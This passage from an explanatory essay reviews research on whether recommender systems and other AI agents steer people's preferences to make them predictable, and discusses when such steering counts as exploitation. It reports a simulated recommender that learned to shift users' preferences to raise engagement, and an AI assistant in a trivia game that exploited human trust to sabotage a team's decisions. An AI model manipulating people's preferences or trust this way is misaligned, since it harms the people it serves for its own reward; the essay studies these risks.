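The argument depends on how far ahead the system plans. Suppose a user clicks on half of the items they see, and that showing them 100 less appealing items, of which they click on 30 per cent, would change their tastes so that they click on 80 per cent from then on. The system would lose 20 clicks during the change and recover them after 67 more items. A system that maximises the next click has no reason to show the less appealing items, although it could still change the user's tastes by accident. The argument also assumes that predictable users click more, but a user who ignores everything is easy to predict and never clicks.

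Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues (2022) simulated this incentive in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. The simulated users adjusted their preferences partly to suit what they expected to see, and some preferences also made them choose less randomly. Given two equally common items that score 1 and 0 for appeal, the most random users would pick the more appealing one 73 per cent of the time, and the least random users 98 per cent.

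The researchers trained one recommender to maximise immediate engagement and another to maximise long-term engagement. The long-term recommender pushed users' preferences into one small region, and the short-term one did the same to a lesser degree. The table gives the average total value of the items users chose, judged by three sets of preferences. The last column uses the preferences users would have developed if they had seen random recommendations.

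| Recommender | Users' current preferences | Users' initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Short-term** | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| **Long-term** | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| **Long-term, with a penalty** | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The penalised recommender's reward gave all three measures equal weight. This recommender got 30 per cent less engagement than the ordinary long-term recommender, but its choices suited users' earlier preferences much better. The simulation shows that a recommender can learn to make users predictable when doing so increases its reward and users respond as the model assumes. Carroll and colleagues built both conditions into the simulation, so it cannot show how often they hold on real platforms.

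### Evidence from real platforms

Feeds can quickly narrow to match a user's interests. For *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran bots that rewatched and liked videos about gaming, food or both, and followed their creators. TikTok began to favour gaming after an average of about 66 videos and food after 140. Over the whole run, 67.4 per cent of the gaming bots' videos and 52.3 per cent of the food bots' videos matched their interest. As the matching content increased, the bots saw fewer new hashtags.

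However, the bots' interests never changed, so the experiment shows how a feed adapts to users who are already predictable. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) also found that the results of such audits are hard to reproduce and soon go out of date.

Real users' tastes seem less settled. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (Masood, Kannan and colleagues, 2025) draws on browsing sessions with 68 people and donated viewing histories covering more than 2.65 million videos. People spent much of each day's viewing on a few topics, but those topics changed often, and people liked the variety. A platform gains little by fixing people's tastes if they get bored. The researchers could predict with 70 per cent accuracy whether someone would watch more than a tenth of a video, but this figure alone does not show whether people became more predictable over time.

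Some evidence suggests that feeds change people as well as adapting to them. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) describes a seven-week experiment on X that randomly gave users either a curated or a chronological feed. Switching to the curated feed increased users' engagement and made their political opinions more conservative. Switching back had no comparable effect, partly because people kept following the conservative activists they had found through the curated feed. Neither switch changed users' partisanship or their hostility towards the other side, so the experiment provides little evidence that the feed made people more extreme.

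A recommender can also make a temporary change in users' behaviour last. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in which a campaign meant to promote social good changed what users did. The recommender learned from this behaviour, and users' higher engagement continued after the campaign ended.

According to *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025), studies by Meta and independent researchers found clear effects on what people saw but smaller and less consistent effects on their attitudes. An independent experiment on X found stronger effects on hostility between political groups when researchers changed how much partisan animosity people saw.

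If Russell is right that extreme users are more profitable, reducing polarisation should also reduce a platform's engagement. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), which tested five alternative ways of ranking posts, reports lower polarisation without a loss of engagement. This is evidence against the idea that platforms need extreme users to keep people engaged, though a system could still push people towards extremes if it had learned to.

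These results concern exposure, opinions and engagement, so they don't directly show whether users become more predictable. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to curated or chronological feeds for several months and comparing how accurately the same forecasting method predicts each group's choices.

### What makes steering exploitative

The most obvious criterion for exploitation is whether the opponent earns less than it would if left alone. By that criterion, the agent exploits the opponent at the second resting point but not at the first. The choice task is harder to judge, because someone who always picked the target would earn 25 cents, the same as someone who always picked the other square. People seeing the target's rewards also served the adversary's goal, so its steering may have cost them little.

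Loss is even harder to measure when steering changes what people want. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, users did best under the long-term recommender when judged by their new preferences, and worst when judged by their old ones. Initial preferences are an imperfect baseline because people's tastes also change without steering. Carroll and colleagues warn against a system that tries to keep preferences static. A stability reward would encourage this if a designer applied it to people's tastes.

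A person can lose options without earning less. But most promises and habits also rule something out, so treating every loss of options as exploitation would include too much. Options are also hard to count. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) reports simulations in which most recommenders led individual shoppers to explore more, while purchases across all shoppers became less diverse. Losing the option to leave matters more than losing variety, because an opponent that can return to 4 does not have to stay at 1.

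Concealment is a warning sign when the steering would fail if people understood it. A person who knew about the hidden rewards in the choice task could look for them when the adversary was least likely to predict it. In *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar et al. describe an AI assistant that joined a trivia game with three people who did not know it was adversarial. It learned how their trust changed and used this to damage the team's decisions.

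Yet exploitation can be open. The driver who never yields relies on other drivers knowing this, and extortion worked best on people who knew they were playing a program. Concealment can also serve a fair aim, as when a trustee tries to equalise earnings without telling the investor.

People cannot consent to steering they don't know about. Participants in Dezfouli and colleagues' study agreed to a consent form before each task, but the researchers do not report whether the form mentioned a program trained to influence them. Even informed consent may mean little if the alternative is worse, as when an opponent gives in to an extortioner. Someone whose tastes have changed may also approve of a feed they would once have rejected. But steering without consent is not always exploitation. For example, the bullies on the bridge never agreed to be punished for taking another driver's turn.

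Steering is therefore best called exploitative when the person loses by it and the agent gains. Concealment and the lack of a way out help explain why the person puts up with the loss. If steering changes the person's preferences so much that no neutral measure of loss remains, a reasonable alternative test is whether they would have accepted the steering beforehand had they understood it.

### Conventions also make people predictable

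Keeping to one side of the road makes drivers predictable, and they all benefit. Suppose two oncoming drivers each get 1 if they pass smoothly and −1 if they block each other. If both choose a side at random, they average 0. If everyone keeps right, they each get 1. The convention removes the option of driving on the left, and most drivers never individually agreed to it, but it leaves nobody worse off. It works better the more widely people know about it. Once more than half of the other drivers keep right, keeping right is a driver's best response.

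Wang and colleagues describe stabilising in similar terms. Their examples of conventions are that faster cars pass on the left and that one volleyball player leaves the ball to the other.

Making people predictable is therefore not exploitation in itself. But a convention can be both stable and unfair, as when one driver in the game of chicken always yields to the other. If two drivers both keep right, neither would gain or lose by trading places, but the opponent at the second resting point would gain 6 by trading places with the ego agent.
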